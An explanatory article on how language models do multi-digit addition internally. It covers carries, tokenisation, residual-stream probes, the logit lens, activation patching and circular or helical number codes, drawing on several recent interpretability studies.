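# Tracing arithmetic inside language models: attention masking, residual-stream probing and the logit lens

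## What happens inside a language model when it does arithmetic?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its predictions fit a large body of text, and the weights come to encode a procedure for doing sums that nobody programmed. The developers can run this procedure, but they have no written description of it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover it by studying the numbers the network produces between input and output, much as a programmer might decompile a program.

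Arithmetic suits this work because every problem has one right answer, and researchers can work out the intermediate results, such as partial sums, carries and the values of variables, beforehand. They can then look for a particular number in a particular place in the model, usually with probing, the logit lens or attention masking. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) applied all three to a single small network of 86 million parameters that they had trained from scratch on worked sums in Indonesian.

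### A sum, column by column

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with 123 + 392 + 136 = 651. On paper, you would add the columns as follows, starting with the units.

| Column | Digits | Column sum | Carry from the right | Total | Digit written | Carry to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3, 2, 6 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens | 2, 9, 3 | 14 | 1 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
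| Hundreds | 1, 3, 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If $t_i$ is the column sum at place $i$ and $c_i$ is the carry into that place (with $c_0 = 0$), the answer's digit there is $s_i = (t_i + c_i) \bmod 10$ and the next carry is $c_{i+1} = \lfloor (t_i + c_i)/10 \rfloor$. A column sum depends only on the digits in its own column, but the carry into a column can depend on every column to its right.

This causes trouble for a language model, which writes from left to right. It has to produce the first digit of the answer, 6, before it has written the 5 and the 1. The hundreds column alone gives 5, so the computation of the first digit has to include the carry from the tens and units columns. Wen and colleagues express what is needed from those columns as a single number. The tens column contributes 14/10 and the units column 11/100, which makes 1.51, and the whole part, 1, is the carry.

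Here the tens column alone is enough to determine the carry into the hundreds, because its sum of 14 produces a carry of 1 regardless of the carry from the units. If the last number were 186, the units would matter. The tens column would sum to 19, the carry of 1 from the units would bring it to 20, and the resulting carry of 2 into the hundreds would make the answer 701. A model that ignored the units would carry only 1 into the hundreds and give 6 as the first digit.

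Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models of roughly seven or eight billion parameters from 2023 and 2024 take this shortcut and look only one column ahead. With two numbers to add, the shortcut leaves the carry uncertain only when the next column sums to 9, as in 147 + 255 = 402. They calculated that a model guessing in that case would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. On prompts without a worked example, Gemma-7B got it right 97.1% of the time and Mistral-7B 94.6%. The match is less close than it appears, because the calculation treats all nineteen possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 comes up one time in ten, which lowers the expected figure to about 95%, so Gemma probably does better than chance when the carry is uncertain. The pattern of errors is better evidence for the shortcut. On five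 sets of 100 problems, both models had trouble with the first digit mainly when the tens digits summed to 9, whether or not the units produced a carry.

Writing the answer backwards, as 156, removes the need to look ahead. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) reports that small models trained this way did much better at adding two numbers, since each digit then depends on only two operand digits and a carry.

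*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that small transformers trained to add four numbers did not learn the digits in the order a person would, even when the output was written backwards, starting with the units digit. An easier rule was available, but the models still learned it in a different way.

### How numbers become tokens

A tokeniser cuts text into units called tokens for the model to process, and each model family has its own fixed vocabulary of tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, Meta's early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. So 651 is three tokens in Qwen and one in Llama 3.

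With single-digit tokens, the model needs only the 6 of 651 at first. Baeumel and colleagues point out that with three-digit tokens it needs all of 651 in one step, so a researcher should expect to find all three digits inside the model at that moment. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so that 1234 becomes 123 and 4, and 12345 becomes 123 and 45. The token 123 stands for different amounts in the two numbers, and only the number's length determines which. *Tokenization counts* (2024) used commas to force grouping from the right instead, and found that the gap in accuracy between the two directions narrowed in larger models.

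### Layers and the residual stream

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds of entries long in small models and can run to tens of thousands in large ones. It keeps one such vector at every token position and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector that is already there. Leaving out a normalisation step, the update at position $i$ in layer $l$ is

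$$a_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(l-1)}\big)$$

$$h_i^{(l)} = a_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(a_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The vector $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ and position $i$. Every layer adds its output to a running sum. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream and describe it as the channel through which layers communicate. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues studied mainly toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but larger models add up their layers' outputs in the same way. They also observe that rotating the whole space of vectors, along with the matrices that act on it, would not change the model's behavior. No single entry of the vector therefore has to represent "carry =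 1". The information can lie in any direction, so finding it requires a tool.

An attention head computes query, key and value vectors for each position from that position's hidden state. To score how much one position should draw on another, it takes the dot product of the first position's query and the second's key, then divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The head then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. A layer runs several attention heads in parallel. A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The software enforces this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero.

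In the example, the hundreds digits 1, 3 and 1 are at different positions, and in a model with single-digit tokens each has its own vector. An MLP can add them only after attention has brought their information to one position.

After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and another softmax converts them into probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it predicts the next token. The model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again, so a model that uses a separate token for each digit needs three forward passes to write 651.

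### Results on the page and results in the vectors

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform. If the model first computes a carry in layer 20 at some position, attention in layer 21 can pass it to later positions, but layers 1 to 20 at those positions can't use it. Once the model has written the carry as a token, every layer can use it because the token enters at the first layer.

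A model makes use of this when it writes out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before its final answer. For the example, it might write that 3 + 2 + 6 is 11, put down 1, carry 1, and go on to the tens. Each line then requires one small calculation. Lumbantobing and Situngkir treat the text as a working memory. They therefore express the probability of producing certain steps and then an answer as the probability of the steps given the problem, times the probability of the answer given the problem and the steps.

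Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on long multiplication to test what the written steps contribute. The model was almost always right with the steps, but without them it began to struggle at three digits by three and failed completely on larger numbers. Accuracy hardly changed when they removed the words from the steps and kept only numbers and symbols, which suggests that the steps helped by storing values and that the words did little.

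They also changed some of the stored values. In 8493 × 7 = 59451, they changed a written carry from 2 to 4, and the model then wrote 59471, the result the false carry leads to. In other cases the change had no such effect. When the model had to multiply by 1, it tended to copy the other number without using the altered carry. So a value can appear in the right place in the chain without affecting the answer.

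A model can also hold a result, such as a carry, in its hidden states without ever writing it in the text. Researchers can't find such a result by reading the output, so they need tools such as residual-stream probes or the logit lens.

### Instruments for reading and intervening

Probing means training a small classifier or regression on a model's hidden states to predict a quantity, such as the carry into the hundreds column, and then testing it on sums not used in training. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), for instance, trained probes on problems like 652 + 185 to predict both the model's output and the correct result.

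The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to a hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. This ranks the tokens, so a researcher can see at which layer the 6 of 651 ranks first.

Attention masking sets chosen attention weights to zero, which stops the model from drawing directly on one part of the text when it processes another. If blocking attention to an earlier carry makes the model much worse at predicting a step, that is evidence that it was using the connection.

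Another technique, activation patching, provides a check on the others. It replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from a run on another input. For example, a researcher runs the prompt "2+3=" and stores the hidden state at the equals sign in some layer. She then runs "2+6=", overwrites the state at the same position and layer with the stored one, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the answer changes from 8 to 5, the patched state was enough to produce the first sum's answer in the second run.

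The effect of patching the vector at the equals sign from "2+3=" into "2+6=" depends on the layer. Before the first layer, the vector contains nothing about the operands, so the answer stays 8. After the last layer, it fully determines the output, so the answer becomes 5. The layers in between are more informative, but a change to 5 there is ambiguous because both sums begin with 2. The vector might hold the finished sum, or only the 3, with the addition still to come. Patching from "1+4=" instead helps distinguish these cases. If the vector holds the finished sum, the answer is again 5, but if it holds only the second operand, the answer is 2 + 4 = 6.

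Researchers often want a measure finer than a flipped answer. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives the rise in the probability of the source answer as a share of the largest rise one would expect:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{P(\text{patched}) - P(\text{target})}{P(\text{source}) - P(\text{target})}$$

If "5" has a probability of 0.98 in the source run, 0.02 in the target run and 0.74 after the patch, the effect is 0.75.

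Patching can also connect written reasoning with results held in a model's hidden states. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) patches single states from a run with written steps into a run where the model must answer the same question immediately. Everything else stays fixed, so any change in the answer comes from the patched state. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) includes a useful control for such experiments. It gradually turns the patched vector towards a random direction while keeping its length, which separates the effect of what the vector encodes from the effect of merely disturbing the model.

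### Decodable, in output form, causally used

Reports on these experiments often describe a model as "having" or "representing" a carry, which can mean three different things. An intermediate result is decodable if a probe can predict it from a hidden state on unseen examples. It is in output form if applying the unembedding to that state already ranks the result's token at or near the top. It is causally used if removing or replacing it changes the model's output as predicted.

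None of these guarantees the others. The carry into the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136 may be decodable and in use without appearing in the logit lens, because the next token is 6, not the carried 1. The lens can also mislead by what it does show. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) warns that the token ranked highest at one layer may be replaced by another in later layers.

Decodability is the easiest of the three to establish and to overrate. A column sum is the sum of three digits. If the hidden state encodes each digit along its own direction, a linear probe can add them itself and output a sum that the model never computed. Even when the decoded result is correct, the model may not use it. Wen and colleagues could decode the right digit from hidden states of Qwen3-4B at positions where the model then wrote a wrong one.

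## Where in the residual stream are digits, carries and results stored?

Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, so a 40-token prompt produces 1,440 hidden states, each a list of 2,560 numbers. A probe tests for one quantity at one layer and token position, so finding where a carry is stored means fitting many probes and comparing their accuracy.

### How to build a probe

Suppose a researcher is looking for the carry into the hundreds column in sums of three numbers, which can be 0, 1 or 2. She first chooses a layer and a token position, such as layer 24 at the last token before the model writes the hundreds digit. She then runs the model on a few thousand sums. For each one she stores the hidden state from that place together with the true carry, which she works out by ordinary arithmetic. She puts some of the sums aside and fits a classifier to the rest. The usual choice is a linear one:

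$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \,(W h + b)_k$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ is a matrix with one row for each possible answer, and $b$ is a list of offsets. Each answer's score is the dot product of its row with $h$, plus its offset, and the probe predicts the answer with the highest score. Fitting the probe means adjusting $W$ and $b$ until the true carries get high scores, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The unembedding works in a similar way, with one row per vocabulary token, but its rows are learned during the model's training rather than fitted to a quantity the researcher chooses.

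The last step is to test the probe on sums left out of its training. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) fitted 7,744 probes across model versions, layers, token positions, columns and quantities. Each probe was trained on at most 192 sums, while the hidden states had 4,096 entries. With fewer examples than entries, a linear classifier can match almost any set of labels, including random ones, so high accuracy on the training sums is not evidence that the hidden states encode the quantity.

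Accuracy on unseen sums also needs a baseline. If 57% of the carries in the test set are 0, a probe can reach 57% accuracy by always predicting 0, even if it has detected nothing about the carry. Researchers either balance the test set so that every answer is equally common, or report the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

The researcher uses a regression to predict a number's size instead of a category. The regression predicts $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ is a single row of weights, and fitting it minimizes the squared difference between the prediction and the true value.

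### A code that is linear in value

Early work on large models relied on such regressions. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, asked LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B about the sum of two numbers of two to ten digits. Because the numbers varied widely in size, they predicted $\log_2 x$. If a linear regression succeeds, the state moves in one fixed direction as the logarithm of the number grows.

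The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every model layer, and probes with an extra nonlinear layer had no clear advantage. But at every model layer, fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the true number. For a number near five billion, a prediction within 1% can still be off by 50 million, which leaves most of the digits undetermined.

A high correlation is also easy to get on these data. If the numbers are spread evenly within each length, a probe that detected only a number's digit count would account for about 99% of the variance in $\log_2 x$. A similar pattern appeared in the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, where the predictions clustered by length. By layer 10 they followed the individual values closely, and in late layers they became noisier again. Zhu and colleagues could also decode an input number from every later token position.

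### A code with one angle per digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes that models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831. If the model stored the total as a single, slightly noisy quantity, near misses such as 831 would be expected. Levy and Geva therefore proposed that the model stores each digit separately, as a position on a circle.

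A digit $d$ has the angle $36° \times d$, which corresponds to the coordinates

$$\big(\cos(2\pi d/10),\ \sin(2\pi d/10)\big)$$

The hundreds digit of 651 is 6, so its angle is 216° and its coordinates are about (−0.81, −0.59). A circular probe is a linear regression that predicts these two coordinates from the hidden state. If it returns (−0.70, −0.66), the arctangent gives an angle of about 223°, and dividing by 36 gives 6.2, which rounds to 6. The reading is correct as long as the angle is off by less than 18°. The tens digit 5 and the units digit 1 are on separate circles, at 180° and 36°.

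On such a circle, adding a number is a rotation. The digit 9 is at 324°, and adding 3 rotates it by 108°, past 360° to 72°, the position of 2. This is the correct last digit of 9 + 3 = 12, but the final angle doesn't show that the rotation passed 360°, so a model that stores digits this way has to store the carry somewhere else.

Levy and Geva trained their probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. Across the layers from the third onwards, the probes recovered all the digits of a number in an average of 91% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. For digits in other bases, accuracy was usually no more than 20%, though base 5 did better than the rest. The base-10 result is more surprising for Llama, which has a single token for every number up to 999 and so does not get the digits separately.

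A probe that placed the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are 0.18° apart, so the predicted angle has to be accurate to within 0.09°.

### Why two probes can disagree about the same state

Even without noise, a digit classifier can work perfectly on hidden states where a value regression fits poorly. Suppose the state stores a digit only as an angle. The best linear regression from the two coordinates to the digit's value predicts 3.5 for a 0 and 5.5 for a 9, because these digits are next to each other on the circle although their values are far apart. The regression accounts for only about 63% of the variance. A ten-way linear classifier on the same coordinates makes no mistakes. If its row for digit $k$ is $(\cos 36k°, \sin 36k°)$, a state that holds 6 scores 1 in row 6 and 0.81 in rows 5 and 7, the next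 highest.

If the residual-stream state stores only a number's size, as a position along a line, a regression predicts the value well. A ten-way linear classifier can divide the line into ten segments, which is enough to identify the hundreds digit of a number below 1,000. It fails on the units digit because numbers ending in 1, for example, occur at every tenth position along the line.

A failed probe is therefore only weak evidence that the information is absent, since the state may hold it in a form that this type of probe can't read. For the same reason, the linear and circular accounts may both be right about the same model.

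Other researchers have proposed codes that combine the two. A Fourier code puts the whole number $x$ on several circles, with coordinates $\cos(2\pi x/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi x/T)$ for several periods $T$. With $T = 10$, the number 651 sits at 36°, the same angle as on a circle for the units digit. With $T = 100$, it sits at 183.6°, whereas a separate circle for the tens digit would put it at 180°. The period-100 angle increases by 3.6° with each number, while the angle for the tens digit stays the same for ten numbers and then jumps by 36°.

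Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that number tokens in three mid-sized models lie on a generalised helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, as described in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026). Adding a straight direction for the number's size turns a circle into a helix.

### Ten thousand long sums in Qwen3-4B

These codes mostly describe numbers that the model has read. *The Shape of Addition* studies the hidden states from which a model writes its answer. Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and recorded the hidden state just before it wrote each digit. Qwen uses one token per digit, so each state corresponds to one column. They stopped the model at its first mistake so that no error could result from an earlier one. They mostly analysed the last layer at the fifth digit of the answer, and chose the sums so that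 carries of 0, 1 and 2 into that column were equally common.

They then used UMAP, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane and tries to keep close neighbours together. The states fell into ten groups, one for each digit the model went on to write. This is expected in the last layer, because only the unembedding lies between these states and the output. More informatively, each group split into three parts according to the incoming carry, so that a 6 from a column sum of 5 with a carry of 1 lay apart from a 6 from a column sum of 6 with no carry.

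States whose column sums have the same last digit form a path through neighbouring groups. For example, a column sum of 5 gives a result digit of 5, 6 or 7 when the carry is 0, 1 or 2, and the path connects the groups for these digits in that order. States for correct answers cluster in these groups, while those for wrong answers mostly lie in the gaps between them.

Two-dimensional maps can create patterns that are not in the data, so Wen and colleagues also measured distances in the full 2,560-dimensional space. They found the same order along the paths, except on those for column sums ending in 8 and 9. Those paths would have to cross from the digit 9 to the digit 0, which are far apart in these states, at opposite ends of a row. Levy and Geva's circle has 0 and 9 side by side, but they studied numbers in the input, and a model may well arrange digits differently when it is about to write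 one.

The three parts of a group could reflect either the carry or the last digit of the column sum, because each determines the other among correct answers with the same output digit. For example, if the model correctly wrote a 6 and the carry was 1, the column sum must have ended in 5.

Wen and colleagues trained linear probes on the same last-layer states, with a balanced set of examples for each quantity.

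| Quantity | Possible answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digit the model writes | 10 | 98.8% |
| Last digit of the column sum | 10 | 98.6% |
| Incoming carry | 3 | 96.8% |
| Correct digit | 10 | 94.9% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 3 | 92.1% |
| Whether the model is right | 2 | 82.4% |

The probe for the correct digit does worse than the probe for the digit the model writes because the two digits differ when the model makes a mistake, and the state is then closer to the wrong digit. Probes do worst at predicting whether the model is right, even though there are only two possible answers. This fits the map, which shows no sharp border between right and wrong answers.

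The residual stream seems to contain the correct column sum even for most of the model's wrong answers. On a set in which half of the model's answers were wrong, a small neural network probe recovered the full column sum, out of 28 possible values, 89% of the time.

Probes for the column sum and the digits performed close to chance until layer 24 of 36, where their accuracy jumped, several layers before the logit lens can read the digit. Before layer 24, the states were grouped by the digit the model had just written. Wen and colleagues also probed the outputs of the attention blocks and the MLPs separately for the carry. Accuracy rose in sharper steps in the attention outputs, and accuracy in the MLP outputs mostly followed, which suggests that attention collects the carry from other positions.

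### The carry potential and off-by-one errors

The fifth quantity in the table is the number that combines all the columns to the right of the current one. With $t_i$ again the column sum at place $i$, the carry potential at that place is

$$\Phi_i = \frac{t_{i-1}}{10} + \frac{t_{i-2}}{100} + \cdots + \frac{t_0}{10^i}$$

For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, this is the familiar 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this continuous quantity with some error and then, in effect, rounds it down. They assume that the error is random and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\delta$ is the part of $\Phi$ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

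$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is larger than $z$. The first term covers estimates that fall below the whole number underneath, which lose a carry, and the second covers those that reach the next whole number, which add one.

For Qwen3-4B, the estimated $\sigma$ is about 0.05. A potential of 1.51 is then about ten standard deviations from the nearest threshold, so an error is practically impossible. In 123 + 392 + 186 = 701, the potential is 2.01. According to the formula, the model's estimate of it falls below 2 about 42% of the time, and the first digit then becomes a 6. In 125 + 396 + 175 = 696, the potential is 1.96, and the estimate reaches 2 about 21% of the time, which makes the first digit a 7. These short sums only illustrate the formula, because $\sigma$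 was estimated from ten-digit sums and a model is likely to be more precise on three digits.

As predicted, the measured errors were frequent when the potential was close to a whole number and rare when it was halfway between two. The formula accounted for 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors. Of 705 wrong digits in one test set, 657 were off by exactly one. The estimated noise rose to 0.12 with four numbers to add and 0.25 with five. At 0.25, the formula gives an error rate of almost 5% even halfway between two thresholds. The first and last digits of the answer did not fit the pattern. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B showed similar curves.

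The error curve alone does not prove that the model stores a continuous quantity. A model that looked only one column ahead, as Baeumel and colleagues describe, would also make errors mainly near whole numbers, because the more distant columns change the carry only there. The states themselves are better evidence, because their position along a path follows the potential and not just the carry. Wen and colleagues also pushed individual states on one path towards a higher or lower carry. Two wrong answers close to a threshold switched to the right digit after a smaller push than was needed to change two correct answers further away.

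### Correcting the model with its own column sums

If the column sum and the carry potential are both readable when the model makes a mistake, they can be used to check its answer. For each digit, Wen and colleagues read the last digit of the column sum with one probe and the potential with another. They then list the carries that are possible if the potential is off by up to 0.1. If the model's digit equals the column sum plus one of these carries, they keep it. Otherwise they replace it with the column sum plus the rounded-down potential.

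If the probes return a column sum of 5 and a potential of 1.51 for the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the only possible carry is 1, so the check accepts a 6 and changes any other digit to 6. For 123 + 392 + 186, the column sum is also 5, but a potential of 2.01 allows a carry of either 1 or 2, so the check accepts the wrong digit 6 as well as the correct digit 7.

This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. It corrected 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the right ones unchanged. The share of fully correct sums rose from 28.1% to 32.4%. Without the allowance of 0.1, the check corrected 44% of the wrong digits but made more of the right ones wrong, and the share of fully correct sums fell to 23.2%.

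The check was no better at repairing off-by-one errors, which Wen and colleagues' theory explains, than at repairing other errors. In the set of 705 errors, it fixed 96 of the 657 that were off by one (15%) and 12 of the 48 others (25%). This is probably because its allowance lets many off-by-one errors through. Wen and colleagues take the check's results as support for their theory and point out that 89% of the repaired digits were off by one, but so were 93% of all errors in the set. A simpler method, which replaces the model's digit with the output of a probe for the correct digit, came close to the check on Qwen3-4B, with 89.1%, and did better on Qwen3-8B.

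In another experiment, probes read both the column sum and the carry, with no allowance, and 86.7% of the digits were correct. Using the true column sum instead of the probe's raised this to 90.5%, and using the true carry instead of the probe's raised it to 96.0%. The carry reading is therefore the less reliable of the two. Either the model represents the carry less precisely or the probes have more trouble extracting it.

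### Carries and result digits after post-training

Qwen's states are easy to read just before it writes a digit. Dalton also looked at earlier points and asked whether the later stages of training change what a probe can find. He used Olmo-3-7B-Instruct because its developers have published a version from after each stage of post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The model learns from example answers in the first stage, from preferences between pairs of answers in the second, and from automatic rewards for answers that a program can check in the third.

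Dalton compared the model after the first stage with the finished one, on sums of two numbers with two, four or six digits. The models wrote a chain of thought before answering. He trained separate linear probes for the carry into a column, the carry out of it and the digit of the result. The table gives the probes' accuracy on unseen sums, averaged over columns and layers.

| Quantity | Token position | Always giving the commonest answer | After the first stage | Finished model |
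|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry in | End of the prompt | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Carry in | Two thirds through the chain | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| Carry in | Answer digits | 57.0% | 66.9% | 63.0% |
| Carry out | End of the prompt | 54.8% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| Carry out | Two thirds through the chain | 54.8% | 58.0% | 57.1% |
| Carry out | Answer digits | 54.8% | 74.9% | 72.2% |
| Result digit | End of the prompt | 25.2% | 22.8% | 22.7% |
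| Result digit | Two thirds through the chain | 25.2% | 19.4% | 20.6% |

Carries were decodable at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, but the result digits were not. This may be because carries are easier for a linear probe to decode, which is a simpler explanation than the model working out the carries first and the digits later. A linear probe can add up a column's digits itself and detect a carry by checking whether the total reaches 10. It can't get the result digit this way, because that digit goes back to 0 when the total reaches 10.

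The probes also had few training examples, at most 192 sums, or about 19 for each digit in a ten-way probe. Only six-digit sums have fifth and sixth columns, and just 17 of those were left for training with the finished model, because Dalton excluded sums where the model failed to finish its chain of thought and the finished model often got stuck on long ones. He also weighted all ten digits equally in training, which puts a probe at a disadvantage when it is compared with always guessing the most common digit. The low figures are therefore weak evidence that the result digit is absent.

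The comparison between the two versions is more reliable because both were tested on the same sums. The average accuracy of decoding the carries never differed between them by more than 3.9 percentage points, so the later stages of training did little to make carries easier to decode. The written reasoning did improve. When Dalton gave each version complete chains of thought written by the other, chains from the finished model led to 95% or 96% correct answers and chains from the earlier version led to 89% or 91%, regardless of which version received them. His attempts to change the model's answers through the decoded carries mostly failed.

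### Quantities that share the same directions

A probe for a carry can succeed by using the digits that produce it, and the same problem affects claims about circles and helices. Kumar and colleagues tried to separate the quantities in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, using addition and multiplication of numbers from 0 to 99. They examined 108 quantities, such as operand digits, carries and column sums, in the hidden state at the equals sign in five layers. They kept only problems the model answered correctly.

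They first tested whether a quantity could be decoded at all, by averaging the states for each of its values and checking whether the averages differed more than they would if the values were shuffled. This is a looser standard than predicting the value on unseen problems. With unmodified states, 89% of the 1,620 combinations of model, layer and quantity passed. Within a layer, however, 78% to 91% of pairs of quantities overlapped more than expected by chance, so a probe for one could partly read the other.

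For each quantity, they then tested which of several shapes, including a line, a circle and a helix, best explained the states. The best fit was a ribbon, their term for a helix whose radius changes as the number grows, in 1,208 of 1,457 cases. In another 230 it was a torus, the doughnut-shaped surface made by combining two circles. These counts include repeats with rescaled or otherwise adjusted states. A ribbon has a straight direction for the size of a number and a circle for a part that repeats, such as the units digit. This would explain why earlier researchers could find a line with one kind of probe and a circle with another.

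Kumar and colleagues next tested whether a shape belongs to the quantity in question or to a related one. In their example, 23 × 17 = 391, the product of the units digits, 3 × 7 = 21, determines both the last digit of the answer, 1, and the carry, 2. A neat arrangement of the answer's last digits may therefore only reflect the arrangement of these products. They removed from the hidden states all the directions that encode related quantities, then fitted the shapes again. They say that a quantity "owns" its shape if the evidence for the shape becomes stronger after the removal, and "inherits" it otherwise.

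Only 253 of 1,330 shapes (19%) were owned. All 253 belonged to quantities that go into a calculation or accumulate during it, such as operands, column sums and partial products. None of the 217 shapes for answer digits and carries were owned.

For some quantities, this outcome is due more to arithmetic than to the models. Two digits whose product ends in 1 must have a product of 1, 21 or 81, so the average state for answers ending in 1 is a weighted average of the average states for these three products. Once the directions that distinguish the products are removed, hardly any information about the last digit can remain in these averages, however the model uses the digit. The test shows that the last digit has no directions at the equals sign beyond those that distinguish the products. The model may still compute the digit there and use it, and Kumar and colleagues found that changing inherited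 shapes affected the model's output about as often as changing owned ones.

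## Does the model use what a probe can read?

If a probe predicts the carry on 97% of unseen sums, the hidden states contain enough information to work it out. But the probe may have computed the carry itself, memorised particular sums, or detected a by-product that has no effect on the model's answer.

### When the probe does the arithmetic

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. They trained probes on the hidden state at the equals sign, from which the model produces the first digit of the answer. Gemma got only about 1% of these sums wrong, and all but one of its 3,329 wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit, so the researchers focused on that digit. They trained the probes on 70% of a data set of 800 sums, about half of them with wrong answers.

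Four kinds of probe were compared in each of the model's 26 layers: a linear regression rounded to the nearest digit, a circular probe, a ten-way linear classifier and a neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units. The regression failed in every layer. The other three improved with depth, and in the last few layers they predicted the digit the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy. They also predicted the correct digit with over 90% accuracy, although the model wrote a wrong one in about half of the sums. Even if all their errors were on the sums the model got wrong, they must have found the correct digit in at least 80% of those sums.

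The probes could have been adding the numbers themselves. Researchers prefer simple probes because a neural network can compute much more than a linear classifier, but here even a linear classifier can compute the hundreds digit if the hidden state encodes the sizes of $a$ and $b$ linearly. Because the totals are below 1,000, the hundreds digit never wraps around to 0, so it equals the integer part of $(a+b)/100$.

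As a check, Sun and colleagues trained neural network probes to read the operands in layer 5, and these recovered the individual digits with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes for the result were just adding the operands, they should therefore have found the correct result in layer 5 too, but they only did well in much deeper layers.

This makes it unlikely that the probes did all the adding themselves. It's still possible, because they had only 560 training sums and the deeper layers may hold the operands in a form that is easier to add. A stronger control would be to train the same probes on a quantity the task doesn't require, such as the difference between the two numbers. If they could read the difference just as well, their accuracy on the sum would be weak evidence that the model computes it.

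### Memorised sums

A probe can also memorize sums. If 652 + 185 is in both the training set and the test set, the probe can learn to match this pair of operands with an 8 without detecting any result. Control tasks measure how well a probe can do by memorizing. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the original version for words, in which the researcher gives each word a random label and trains a probe to predict it.

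For arithmetic, a researcher could assign each pair of operands a random digit and keep it fixed every time the pair appears. Nothing in the model's training would lead it to encode these digits, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. If the probe reaches 95% accuracy on the real digits and 90% on the random ones, the 95% is very weak evidence that the model encodes the real digits.

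The simplest precaution is to put each expression and its reversed form in the same set, either training or test, so that 185 + 652 stays with 652 + 185. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) does the same with questions about cause and effect and their reversed versions, and adds a control with shuffled labels. After such a split, a probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance on the test set.

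### The right digit behind a wrong answer

Sun and colleagues also probed written reasoning. They took addition-only word problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones and had Gemma write each step as an equation. They trained probes at the equals signs of 685 steps, about half of which were wrong. The ten-way classifier and the neural network again predicted the model's own digit with about 92% accuracy, and the circular probe reached about 85%. Accuracy for the correct digit was between 80% and 90% in the best layers.

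One probe can read the digit the model will write and another the correct digit, and a disagreement between them suggests an error. Some of the error detectors compared two probes in this way, while others predicted directly whether the model was right. On plain sums, most detectors were over 90% accurate and some came close to 95%. On written steps, accuracy was 80% to 90%, and detectors trained only on plain sums were still about 85% accurate. When Gemma reasoned in ordinary sentences, the best detector was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

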